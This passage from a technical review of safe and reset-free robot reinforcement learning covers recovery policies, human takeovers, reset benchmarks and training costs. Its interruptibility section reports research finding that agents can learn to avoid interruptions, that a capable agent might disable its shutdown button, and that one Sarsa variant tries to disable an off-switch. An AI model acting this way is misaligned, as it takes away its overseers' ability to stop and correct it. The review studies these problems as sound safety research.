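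More imitation can lead to more falls. On HalfCheetah, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the reward from 4,770 to 5,886 but also increased falls from 33 to 142. On Ant, a $\lambda$ of 1 led to an average of 7,738 falls, compared with 423 at 0.001. The team chose 0.001 for all three robots to keep falls low.

### Tests with recovery switched off

After training, Daneshmand and colleagues froze each task policy, removed its random variation and tested it with the recovery policy disabled. The table shows averages over ten seeds, except for two Go1 entries in the full results, which used slightly fewer.

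| Training method | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 299 | 939 | 3,555 | 1,113 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 83 | 972 | 1,926 | 1,593 |
| Adapted method of Yang and colleagues | 70 | 974 | 126 | 1,951 |
| Recovery actions treated as the task policy's own | 1,215 | 460 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Masking and calculated value, no imitation | 433 | 688 | 3,196 | 1,310 |
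| Full SafeExplorer | 3,124 | 90 | 4,821 | 912 |

On Ant, only the full method produced a task policy that worked well alone. It earned 3,124, while the next best variant earned 1,215 with 460 falls. The Ant policies were trained with a wider safe region than in the main experiments, so the 3,124 does not show that Ant did better without recovery than with it.

The methods with the most falls probably had one in nearly every test episode. If so, SafeExplorer's policy fell in roughly 9% of episodes on Ant and 47% on Go1, close to the 0.12 and 0.39 falls per episode in the earlier measurements. On Go1 the policy also earned less reward alone than with the recovery policy, so removing the recovery policy would reduce performance somewhat and safety a great deal.

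The Go1 results also show that a second policy can hold back learning. When run alone, the task policies from all the other methods that trained with recovery earned less reward than PPO and fell more often. These runs used a narrow safe region, so the task policies had little practice outside it. With a much wider region, the reward for the adapted version of Recovery RL rose from 1,926 to 3,788, close to PPO's 4,063 in that batch. SafeExplorer still had the highest reward, but it fell only slightly less often than PPO (1,005 times against 1,054), and four of its own variants had fewer falls.

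On HalfCheetah, the leading methods differed by no more than the variation between seeds. A test with recovery disabled is most informative on robots whose task policy might depend on recovery.

### Should the agent learn from a takeover at all?

SAILR trains the task policy to avoid takeovers, on the assumption that a takeover signals danger. But a person may also interrupt a robot for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and the robot can then learn to avoid actions that were safe.

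*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns 0. Going out therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designer wanted it to go out. A more capable agent might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

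They want the agent to learn as if no interruption would ever happen again. To define this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy:

$$\pi'(a|s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

The function $I(s)$ indicates whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that acts during one, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is at the edge of a cliff and the interruption policy makes it step back. An agent is safely interruptible if its underlying policy $\pi$ tends towards the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even though interruptions shaped the experience it learned from.

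Q-learning has this property because its update does not depend on which action the agent takes next. Sarsa's update does, so interruptions lower its estimates for the states where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong report that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, classifies policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, as not safely interruptible, like unmodified Sarsa.

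The guarantee for Q-learning has conditions that don't suit a robot near a ledge. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, which rules out irreversible states. Q-learning must also keep exploring forever, so $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly. This lets the agent sometimes experience the uninterrupted task and learn what it is like. Under one permitted schedule, $\theta_t=1-1/\log t$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. On the platform, some of those ignored interruptions would lead to falls.

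An off-policy algorithm is also neutral only if its records contain the actions that the robot executed. Recovery RL's relabelled records do not, so its task policy learns a task that includes takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the best policy for such a task is not always safely interruptible. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step on a route with interruptions or 0.9 on a route without them. With $\gamma=0.5$ and interruptions at least half the time, the discounted return is less than 1.75 on the first route and 1.8 on the second, so the agent takes the second. If nobody interrupted, the first route would have the higher return, at 2.

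*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. It finds that some algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that covers this work, describes a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified actions and tries to disable an off-switch.

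Whether the task policy should ignore takeovers depends on why they happen. When a takeover happens because of rain, as with the warehouse robot, it carries no information about the robot's mistakes, and the task policy should ignore it. But a takeover at the ledge does carry that information, and if the designer plans to remove the second policy and cannot allow falls during training, such takeovers may be the only evidence from which the task policy can learn to avoid the ledge.

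### Avoiding takeovers does not specify the task

An agent that learns only to avoid takeovers can avoid them in useless ways. For example, the robot on the platform could stand still. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study this problem in a setting where the agent does not know the task reward. An expert watches and can press an emergency stop, which ends the attempt without showing what the agent should have done. The agent starts with a prior policy that encodes some useful knowledge of the task, for example from imitating demonstrations.

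They describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action, $d(s,a)$. If the agent may choose its actions at random, all the achievable lists of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the expert stops the agent after action $a$ in state $s$. The overall rate of interventions is

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

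This is linear in $d$, so the policies with the fewest interventions form a face of the polytope, which can be a single corner or an entire side. If the expert stops every departure from a deterministic best policy, the face is a single corner, and avoiding interventions solves the task. If the expert objects to only one action in one state, the face contains a wide range of policies, many of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the expert is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face.

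Something has to choose among these policies. The researchers prove that no rule for choosing can be best for every possible reward whenever the face contains more than one point. Their method, RIFT, stays close to the prior policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the prior's, and $\omega$ sets the penalty for differing. The exact solution leads to no more interventions than the prior policy, and to fewer unless the prior already had the minimum. This guarantee does not cover success at the task.

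In a simulated lunar landing, the expert intervened when the spaceship descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from interventions, avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. Across three simulated environments, RIFT's advantage was largest when the expert gave little information and the prior policy was good. RLIF did well when the interventions were highly informative.

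RIFT cannot compensate for a prior that contains no information beyond the interventions. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy on the intervention signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. Part of RIFT's theory assumes that some policy can avoid interventions altogether, although RIFT still beat RLIF when the team added random false alarms and missed interventions.

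The experts in these experiments were programs, mostly based on policies already trained with the true reward, and the team did not test human supervisors. Most of the systems in earlier sections also have a task reward, which would rule out standing still on the platform. But a task reward cannot make up for dangers that the trigger misses. On the surgical robot in the Recovery RL experiments, every violation happened without a takeover, so a policy that had learned to avoid takeovers perfectly could still have hit the obstacles.

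## Training for long periods with few human resets

A physical robot can train only while someone is available to reset it. Suppose the robot on the platform makes ten decisions a second and trains for a million steps, which takes about 28 hours. If it needs a hard reset every 1,000 steps, a person has to carry it back every 100 seconds, a thousand times in all. With a hard reset every 200,000 steps, the person has to do this only five times, about every five and a half hours.

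Between visits, the robot has to set up its own practice. Once it has walked to the far end of the platform, it has to move away before it can practise walking there again. If it gets stuck just after a visit, it can lose more than five hours of training before anyone notices.

### A benchmark with rare resets

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, introduced EARL, a set of simulated tasks that measure how well agents learn under these conditions. They model a hard reset as an event that can happen at any step with a small probability $\epsilon$:

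$$\tilde p(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=(1-\epsilon)\,p(\cdot\,|\,s,a)+\epsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

Here $p$ gives the normal dynamics, $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, and a reset comes every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Ordinary experiments use an $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.01, which lets a robot run alone for a few seconds or minutes between resets. Sharma and colleagues consider it reasonable to arrange one reset every few hours or days, which they put at 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. The benchmark uses fixed reset intervals of 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task.

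The EARL benchmark has six tasks. In the first three, a gripper puts a mug on one of four coasters, a robot arm closes a door, and another arm inserts a peg into a hole. These tasks reward only success, so EARL supplies 10 to 24 demonstrations for each, half of them showing how to undo the task. In the other three, an arm operates kitchen fittings such as a microwave and a burner, a four-fingered hand picks up a lightbulb, and a small four-legged robot walks to targets inside a pen.

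The benchmark scores agents in two settings. In the deployment setting, training is only practice for later use. Every 10,000 steps, the benchmark tests the current task policy for ten episodes from the normal starting states, and the agent never learns from these tests. If $J(\pi_t)$ is the policy's expected return at step $t$ and $J(\pi^*)$ is the best possible return, the score is the total shortfall:

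$$\mathbb{D}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)$$

A low deployment score means the agent learned quickly. In the continuing setting, the agent does useful work while it learns, and its score is the average reward per step over its lifetime. For a cleaning robot, the deployment score measures how well it can clean a messy home after practising, and the continuing score measures how clean the home stays throughout.

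An agent that earns more reward during training can do worse in deployment. On the mug task, an agent with no second policy averaged a reward of 0.012 per step during training, compared with 0.005 for an agent that kept going back to the start. But in deployment tests, its final policy scored only 0.32 out of 1, while the other agent's scored 0.94. Once the mug is on the coaster, the agent earns a reward at every step by leaving it there, but gets no further practice. The same thing happened with the ball and cup in the Leave No Trace experiments.

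### What goes wrong when resets become rare

Sharma and colleagues first tested an ordinary agent on two simpler simulations, a running cheetah and a swimming fish. They trained it with soft actor-critic and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply in both as resets became rarer.

The cheetah's performance drops without resets, which is surprising because it runs on an endless plane and has no need to go back. The researchers attribute the drop to how the agent learns its Q-values. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next step, and without resets this chain can be 200,000 steps long, which makes learning unstable. They cut the chain by using only the immediate reward as the target at every 1,000th step, as if the episode had ended there. This biases the estimates because it ignores later rewards, but it largely restored the cheetah's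 performance.

It did not help the fish, which has to reach a target. After reaching it, the fish must swim away before it can practise again, but the task reward does not encourage it to do so.

The agent without a second policy in the main benchmark already included this correction. It scored 0.32 on the mug task and zero on the door and the peg, while the same algorithm with a hard reset every few hundred steps scored 0.80, 1.00 and 1.00. Adding a second policy closed the gap on the mug and the door, but no method made real progress on the peg or in the kitchen. With the lightbulb, the best score with rare resets was 729, against 2,029 with frequent resets. In the pen, the scores were −186 and −42 respectively, although the paper's text describes this as a win for the method with rare resets.

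Sharma and colleagues compared where agents went with and without frequent resets. Without them, a gripper drifted into the corners of the table, a peg got stuck around the goal box, and a walking robot wandered far from its targets. Frequent resets keep an agent in the part of the environment where the task takes place.

Practising from unusual positions also made the mug policy less sensitive to where it started. In tests from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its score, while the one trained by returning to the start lost 14.3%.

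### Where the second policy should take the agent

In this line of research, the second policy (usually called a backward policy) takes over on a timer or after the task policy succeeds, rather than when danger is near. It sets up the next attempt, which can begin anywhere during training. Returning the agent to the start lets it practice from where the tests begin, but other places may be better for learning.

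Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, argue for states that appear in demonstrations of the task. They start from a 2002 theorem by Kakade and Langford, which limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to

$$\max_s\frac{\rho^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where $\rho^*(s)$ is the share of time the best policy spends in state $s$ and $\mu(s)$ is the chance that practice starts there. Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time near the hole with the peg in its grip, but practice starts there only once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio for that state is 100. If practice starts were distributed like the best policy's visits, the ratio would be 1 everywhere.

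The team tested this idea on the mug task with ordinary hard resets. Starting episodes from states that the best policy visits, instead of the usual starting states, sped up learning and improved final performance by nearly 18%.

Their method, MEDAL, trains the second policy to reach such states. A classifier $C(s)$ learns to estimate the probability that a state came from the demonstrations rather than from the second policy's own movements. The second policy then earns the reward

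$$r(s)=-\log\big(1-C(s)\big)$$

A state that the classifier rates at 0.9 earns a reward of about 2.3, and one rated at 0.1 earns about 0.1. As the second policy gets better at visiting the demonstrated states, the classifier can no longer distinguish the states it visits from the demonstrated ones, and its ratings approach 0.5. The designer has to provide demonstrations but, unlike in Leave No Trace, doesn't have to write a reset reward.

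The table compares final policies on the three EARL tasks with demonstrations. Scores are averages over five seeds, with a maximum of 1.

| Where practice starts | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherever the last attempt ended | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Start state | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| States chosen to suit current skill | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Demonstrated states (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
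| Start state, with frequent hard resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MEDAL clearly outperforms returning to the start only on the peg task, and the size of that advantage is quite uncertain because MEDAL's score of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.16. Sharma and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison that changed only the examples the classifier treated as good. The agent learned more slowly when these were start states instead of demonstrated states. The demonstrations alone do not explain the results, because a policy that simply copied them failed completely on the mug task.

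Another option is to end each attempt where a different task begins. If opening the door is a task in its own right, a robot that practises opening it also sets up its next attempt at closing it. No time goes on movements whose only use is to reset the scene. In the EARL paper, Sharma and colleagues write the training reward for this approach as

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[s\in\mathcal{S}_k]$$

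The regions $\mathcal{S}_1,\dots,\mathcal{S}_K$ divide up all the possible states, and $r_k$ is the reward for task $k$. The robot practises whichever task belongs to the region it is in. If it drops an object, for example, it practises picking the object up.

*Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) used this scheme to teach a robot complex manipulation skills, in simulation and on hardware, without explicit resets or human intervention. The hardware results are stronger evidence of practicality than MEDAL's simulations. However, EARL did not include the method in its comparison, so it is unclear how it would do on the same tasks. The designer also has to find a set of tasks such that wherever one ends, another can start, which is easy for opening a door and harder for cracking an egg.

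### Learning to walk back and forth

This approach suits walking because walking backward undoes walking forward. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used it to train a Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, entirely on hardware.

At the start of each episode, a simple program checked where the centre of the training area was. The robot practised walking forward if the centre was in front of it and backward if the centre was behind. Simply alternating directions would not have worked, because the robot may learn one faster and gradually leave the area. Each direction had its own policy, Q-function and stored experience.

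The scheme assumes that even a poorly trained policy usually moves the robot slightly in the right direction. In practice, the robot began to move at least a centimetre after 10 to 20 attempts. The system ended an episode early if the robot was close to the boundary and heading towards it. The Q-values still included the rewards the robot could have earned by walking on, because treating the early ending as a failure would have taught the robot that walking well near the boundary was bad.

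Ha and colleagues limited falls by constraining a single policy instead of adding a second one. The constraint limited the body's pitch to within 15 degrees and its roll to within 30 degrees, and the algorithm adjusted the constraint's weight during training. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning, compared with more than 100 times without the constraint. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls still, but finding that weight takes many trial runs, which is impractical on hardware.

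After a fall, a controller the team had written by hand stood the Minitaur robot up again. This took more than 12 seconds, longer than an episode. The robot's simple legs made the controller fairly easy to write, and the team planned to replace it with a learned recovery policy.

The robot learned to walk in both directions in about an hour and a half, in a flat 5 by 2 metre area. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system that trained a single walking policy on the same type of robot needed hundreds of interventions.

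The robot needed more help on difficult surfaces. It took 5.5 hours to learn to walk on a soft foam mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats full of crevices. Each surface required 20 to 30 manual resets, or roughly one every 10 to 15 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby. Ha and colleagues attribute most of the increase in resets to the smaller training areas. Their simulations support this, since the robot left small areas more often than large ones, but the physical tests also changed the surface and the length of training.

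In every simulated area, a robot whose walking direction was chosen based on its position left the area 5% to 10% as many times as one with a single walking task. The team also had to prepare the real training area by hanging the robot's cables from a swinging rod above it, because the robot kept getting tangled in them as it turned.

### Knowing when to call a person

A robot that trains unattended also needs a way to ask for help when it is stuck. In EARL's framework, the agent starts with a budget for such requests, each request uses some of it, and training ends when it runs out. The framework does not specify when to make a request. In Leave No Trace, the agent makes one only after several failed attempts to return to a starting state.

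*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method in which the agent decides whether to request a reset based on its current state. PAINT trains a classifier $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, meaning that the agent could still get back to its starting states. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent stops and requests a hard reset.

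The classifier needs labelled examples, but having a person label every state would require the human effort that the method is meant to reduce. PAINT avoids this because the label changes at most once between resets. Once the robot enters a state from which it cannot get back to the start, every later state in that run is also irreversible. To label the whole run, the person only has to find the point where the robot became stuck.

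A binary search finds the point where the robot got stuck. The person looks at the middle of the run and decides whether the robot could still have returned. If it could, it got stuck in the second half or not at all, and the search continues there. If it couldn't, the search continues in the first half. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so a run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 answers instead of 25,000. The person gives them during the same visit as the reset.

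PAINT also uses the labels to make the agent avoid getting stuck. If an action leads to an irreversible state, its Q-value has the fixed target

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward and $\epsilon$ is here a small extra penalty. This is the return from receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever, so in a deterministic environment every irreversible choice scores lower than every reversible one. For states without labels yet, the algorithm mixes this target with the ordinary one, using the classifier's estimate as the weight.

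Xie and colleagues prove that if the classifier is never wrong by more than $\delta$, the resulting policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best one. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to 220, although the best possible return is only 100. As with the similar bounds for takeovers, it gives no useful assurance unless the estimates are extremely accurate.

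The method did well in simulation. The table gives averages over five seeds for versions of the mug and peg tasks in which the robot can permanently lose the object, and for a cheetah that can end up on its back. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

| Task | Hard resets | Labels | Labels per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 80 | 1,021 | 13 |
| Peg | 124 | 2,083 | 17 |
| Cheetah | About 750 | 8,748 | 12 |

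The number of labels per reset is close to what binary search would require. On the mug and peg tasks, Xie and colleagues report that PAINT needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, or one every 42 minutes at ten steps a second. Its requests for resets also became rarer as training went on. Leave No Trace needed considerably more resets on both tasks. MEDAL, which has no rule for requesting help, used only 10 resets but made no meaningful progress. On the cheetah task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a method that received a label at each of three million steps, so using few labels added little to the number of resets.

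The classifier can still be wrong in both directions. In a maze task, it rated almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have returned from. This happened to help by keeping the agent on the route, but in a task with several good routes it could rule out some of them. The opposite error is more serious for an unattended robot. If the robot has trained for a long time without getting stuck, the classifier has no examples of being stuck, so the robot may not request help when it does get stuck.

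Labelling also takes time. At ten seconds per answer, the 2,083 labels for the peg would take nearly six hours. A person may not always know the answer, since judging whether a robot could have retrieved a peg from an awkward corner is harder than seeing that the peg is on the floor. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

### Taking over when progress stops

A robot can also waste time without getting stuck or doing anything dangerous, for example when it keeps pressing a memory module against the edge of its slot. A safety critic would not flag this, and neither would a classifier of irreversible states. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of stalling as the main source of human work in systems where people supervise a robot and correct it by remote control.

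Their system trains a recovery policy to take over some of those corrections. Unlike the recovery policies in earlier sections, this one aims for a state with more progress on the task rather than a safer one.

1. The task policy proposes an action. A model that processes images and text predicts a compressed representation of what the cameras will see one step later.
2. The system estimates the value of that predicted future on a scale from 0, no progress, to 1, task complete. It learns this scale beforehand from recordings of successful and failed attempts.
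3. It combines the last eight changes in value into a risk score.
4. If the score is high enough, the system searches its memory for a similar situation in an earlier attempt and retrieves a more advanced state that the robot went on to reach.
5. The recovery policy, which has learned by imitating such recoveries, carries out eight actions towards that state. The results go into the task policy's training data.
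6. If a human supervisor sees something unsafe or unfamiliar, the supervisor takes control.

Let $V_t$ be the value at step $t$ and $\Delta V_t$ its change since the previous step. The risk is

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^i\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

The expected progress per step is 0.005, a modest requirement, since an attempt that succeeds in 42 steps gains about 0.024 per step on average. The rule uses the trend rather than the value itself because a robot often passes through low-value states while it adjusts its grip, and a rule based on low value alone would interrupt it.

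If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.02. If it has just reached 0.3 with gains of 0.02 per step, $R_t$ is about −0.06. The system converts the risk to a score between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, which gives 0.505 and 0.485 in these two cases, and takes over at 0.5 or above. Read literally, the formula triggers a takeover whenever the weighted average gain is 0.005 or less. The factor $1-V_t$ should make takeovers less likely near the end of a task, but it can't affect the decision because it never changes the sign of $R_t$. The appendix describes training the trigger on recorded moments when the value declined, levelled off or dropped suddenly, so the real system probably doesn't follow the formula exactly.

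Deng and colleagues tested the system on a physical UR7e robot arm with five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They added it to HIL-SERL, a method in which the robot learns from human corrections as well as its own experience. For comparison, they also added Failure-aware RL, another 2026 method, which trains a recovery policy and a predictor of failures.

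| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | Not applicable |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with Failure-aware RL | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The share of steps under human control fell by 57%, with reductions on all five tasks. On towel folding, the hardest to supervise, it dropped from 49.8% to 24.1%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, a relative increase that the paper reports as 8.6%. With 20 test episodes per task, that is seven more successes in 100, which could easily be chance, so the reduction in human effort is the more convincing result.

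The comparison with Failure-aware RL is less informative because its failure predictor performed poorly in Deng and colleagues' implementation. The predictor's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.33 on the memory module and 0.25 on the towel. A better predictor might have produced a different result.

The team also tested the system with individual parts removed on the eggplant and memory module tasks. Humans controlled 11.1% of steps with the full system, 16.9% without the value trend, and 16.1% without the retrieved targets. Removing either part lowered the success rate from 95% to 85%. HIL-SERL alone averaged 30.5% human control on the same tasks, so most of the reduction in human control remained when either part was removed.

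These percentages measure how often a person controlled the robot, not how often a person reset the scene or how long someone had to watch. PAINT lets the supervisor leave until the agent calls, but in UniIntervene's loop the person has to notice when help is needed. The percentages also cover only the training runs, not the work of making the earlier recordings and building the memory of recoveries. Deng and colleagues warn that recovery may be less reliable for kinds of failure missing from the memory, and those are the cases where the supervisor still has to step in.

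## What a second policy costs and saves

Researchers often sum up the price of training as sample efficiency, the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. For an agent with two policies, this figure runs together or leaves out several costs:

- steps on which the task policy acts
- steps on which the second policy acts
- data for pretraining the second policy
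- violations
- hard resets
- final reward lost because the trigger kept the task policy away from useful behaviour

A second policy typically adds steps and pretraining in exchange for fewer violations and hard resets. Everything on the list except the lost reward can be converted into time:

$$C=\Delta t\,(N_{\text{task}}+N_{\text{second}}+N_{\text{pre}})+t_{\text{reset}}\,R+t_{\text{repair}}\,F$$

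Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and the three $N$ terms count steps. $R$ is the number of hard resets and $F$ is the number of violations, each multiplied by the average time that one reset or violation adds. In a simulator the last two terms are almost zero, so a second policy saves very little time.

### When extra steps save time

Suppose the robot on the platform can learn to walk in two ways, with steps of 0.05 seconds. A single policy needs 100,000 steps and 200 hard resets. With a reset policy, the robot needs 160,000 steps in total but only 80 hard resets. If a hard reset takes $t$ seconds, and nothing breaks, the two totals are equal when

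$$5{,}000+200t=8{,}000+80t$$

which gives $t=25$. The reset policy saves time once a hard reset takes more than 25 seconds. At 10 seconds per reset, training takes 7,000 seconds without it and 8,800 with it. At 60 seconds, the totals are 17,000 and 12,800 seconds, so the reset policy saves more than an hour. Measured in steps alone, it is 60% worse in both cases.

Eysenbach and colleagues also note that a stricter threshold for their trigger can shorten training on a real robot even if the agent needs more steps. On the pusher task, their agent learned more slowly than the conventional agent but needed fewer hard resets, so whether it trained in less time depends on how long a reset takes.

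Pretraining raises the break-even point. If the reset policy first needed 60,000 steps of practice on the robot, it would save time only if a hard reset took more than 50 seconds. If five tasks shared that practice equally, the threshold would drop to 30 seconds.

The effect on human labour depends on how much supervision the robot needs. If a person comes only when the robot needs a reset, the reset policy saves labour however short a reset is, because it cuts the number of visits from 200 to 80. If someone has to watch the robot throughout, labour equals total training time, and the 25-second threshold applies again.

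### What theory says about resets

In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) give what they believe is the first guarantee on how many hard resets a learning agent needs. In their model, the agent trains for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Each episode begins where the last one ended, unless the agent entered a state that requires a hard reset. The agent doesn't know in advance which states those are.

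They track the expected number of resets and the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that never needs a reset:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{\pi}(s^k)-V^{\pi_k}(s^k)\Big)$$

Here $s^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used, and $V$ is the expected reward over the episode. The goal is for the total number of resets and the total loss to grow more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so that their averages per episode shrink towards zero.

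Their method puts a price on resets. If $P^\pi(s^k)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ needs a reset in episode $k$, its score at price $\lambda$ is

$$L_k(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi(s^k)-\lambda(s^k)\,P^\pi(s^k)$$

One learning algorithm chooses the policy to make the score high, and another chooses the price to make it low. Each has its own regret, the amount by which a fixed choice would have beaten the choices it made. The main theorem bounds the resets by the sum of these two regrets:

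$$\text{Resets}(K)\ \le\ R_{\text{policy}}+R_{\text{price}}(\lambda^*)$$

The proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that never needs a reset, and let $\hat\lambda$ be a price high enough that no other policy scores better. Set $\lambda^*=\hat\lambda+1$. Raising the price by 1 lowers a score by exactly the probability of a reset, so

$$P^{\pi_k}(s^k)=L_k(\pi_k,\hat\lambda)-L_k(\pi_k,\lambda^*)$$

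At price $\hat\lambda$ the agent's policy scores no better than $\pi^*$, and the score of $\pi^*$ is the same at every price because it never needs a reset. With $\lambda_k$ as the price actually used in episode $k$, this gives

$$P^{\pi_k}(s^k)\le\big[L_k(\pi^*,\lambda_k)-L_k(\pi_k,\lambda_k)\big]+\big[L_k(\pi_k,\lambda_k)-L_k(\pi_k,\lambda^*)\big]$$

The first bracket, summed over all episodes, is the policy learner's regret, and the second is the price learner's. A similar argument bounds the lost reward. Any pair of algorithms whose regrets grow more slowly than $K$ therefore limits both totals.

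It is harder to show that one policy $\pi^*$ can serve for every episode, because the best policy under a constraint generally depends on where the episode starts, and here the starting states depend on what the agent did before. Requiring exactly zero resets removes this problem, because in each state the agent can rule out every action that raises the chance of a reset above the lowest achievable level, then maximise reward with the remaining actions. SAILR's trigger would block the same actions if its threshold were zero and its recovery policy were the safest possible.

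For one class of environments, Nguyen and Cheng construct an algorithm for which both totals grow at most in proportion to

$$(B+1)\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action, and $B$ limits the size of the price function's weights. Four times as many episodes double the bound, so the bound on resets per episode halves. An earlier algorithm for constrained problems has the same growth rate, but it assumes that every episode starts from the same distribution, which on a real robot usually means a reset every time. In this setting, giving up routine resets does not worsen the rate.

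The bound doesn't help in planning an experiment. If $d=10$ and $H=100$, and we ignore $B$, constants and logarithms, it drops below one reset per episode only after $10^{11}$ episodes, which would take about 16,000 years at 0.05 seconds per step.

The assumptions are also strong:

- From every starting state, some policy must avoid a reset with certainty. A platform where a gust of wind can blow over any robot does not qualify.
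- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the indicator of reset states must all be linear in features that the designer knows.
- The price function must also be linear in known features, with known limits on its weights.

Even if a safe policy exists from the first state, the number of resets can grow in proportion to $K$ under any algorithm. After one mistake, the reset might put the agent in a state from which every action leads to another reset.

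The algorithm has no second policy, so the theorem does not apply to Leave No Trace or its successors. The algorithm also explores optimistically, overestimating the reward of untried actions and underestimating their risk of a reset. This is the opposite of the conservative critic that Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained. Optimism makes sense when the goal is a low total over a very long run, because a mistake provides information for every later episode, but it makes much less sense when a mistake could destroy the robot.

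### SafeExplorer's falls, with pretraining included

Falls need to be counted the same way. Daneshmand and colleagues trained SafeExplorer and plain PPO for equal numbers of steps on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1, and its final reward matched or exceeded PPO's.

These ratios leave out the falls that occurred while training the recovery policies. The paper also counts those falls, and including them changes the result considerably.

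| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls in SafeExplorer's task training | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls in recovery pretraining | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction, task training only | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction, pretraining charged to one run | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| Reduction, pretraining shared by 40 runs | 200× | 29× | 18× |

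If $n$ training runs use the same recovery policy, the reduction is

$$\frac{F_{\text{PPO}}}{F_{\text{task}}+F_{\text{pre}}/n}$$

where the three $F$ terms are the first three rows of the table. The reduction reaches half its training-only value when $n=F_{\text{pre}}/F_{\text{task}}$, which is about 11 runs on HalfCheetah, 20 on Ant and 7 on Go1.

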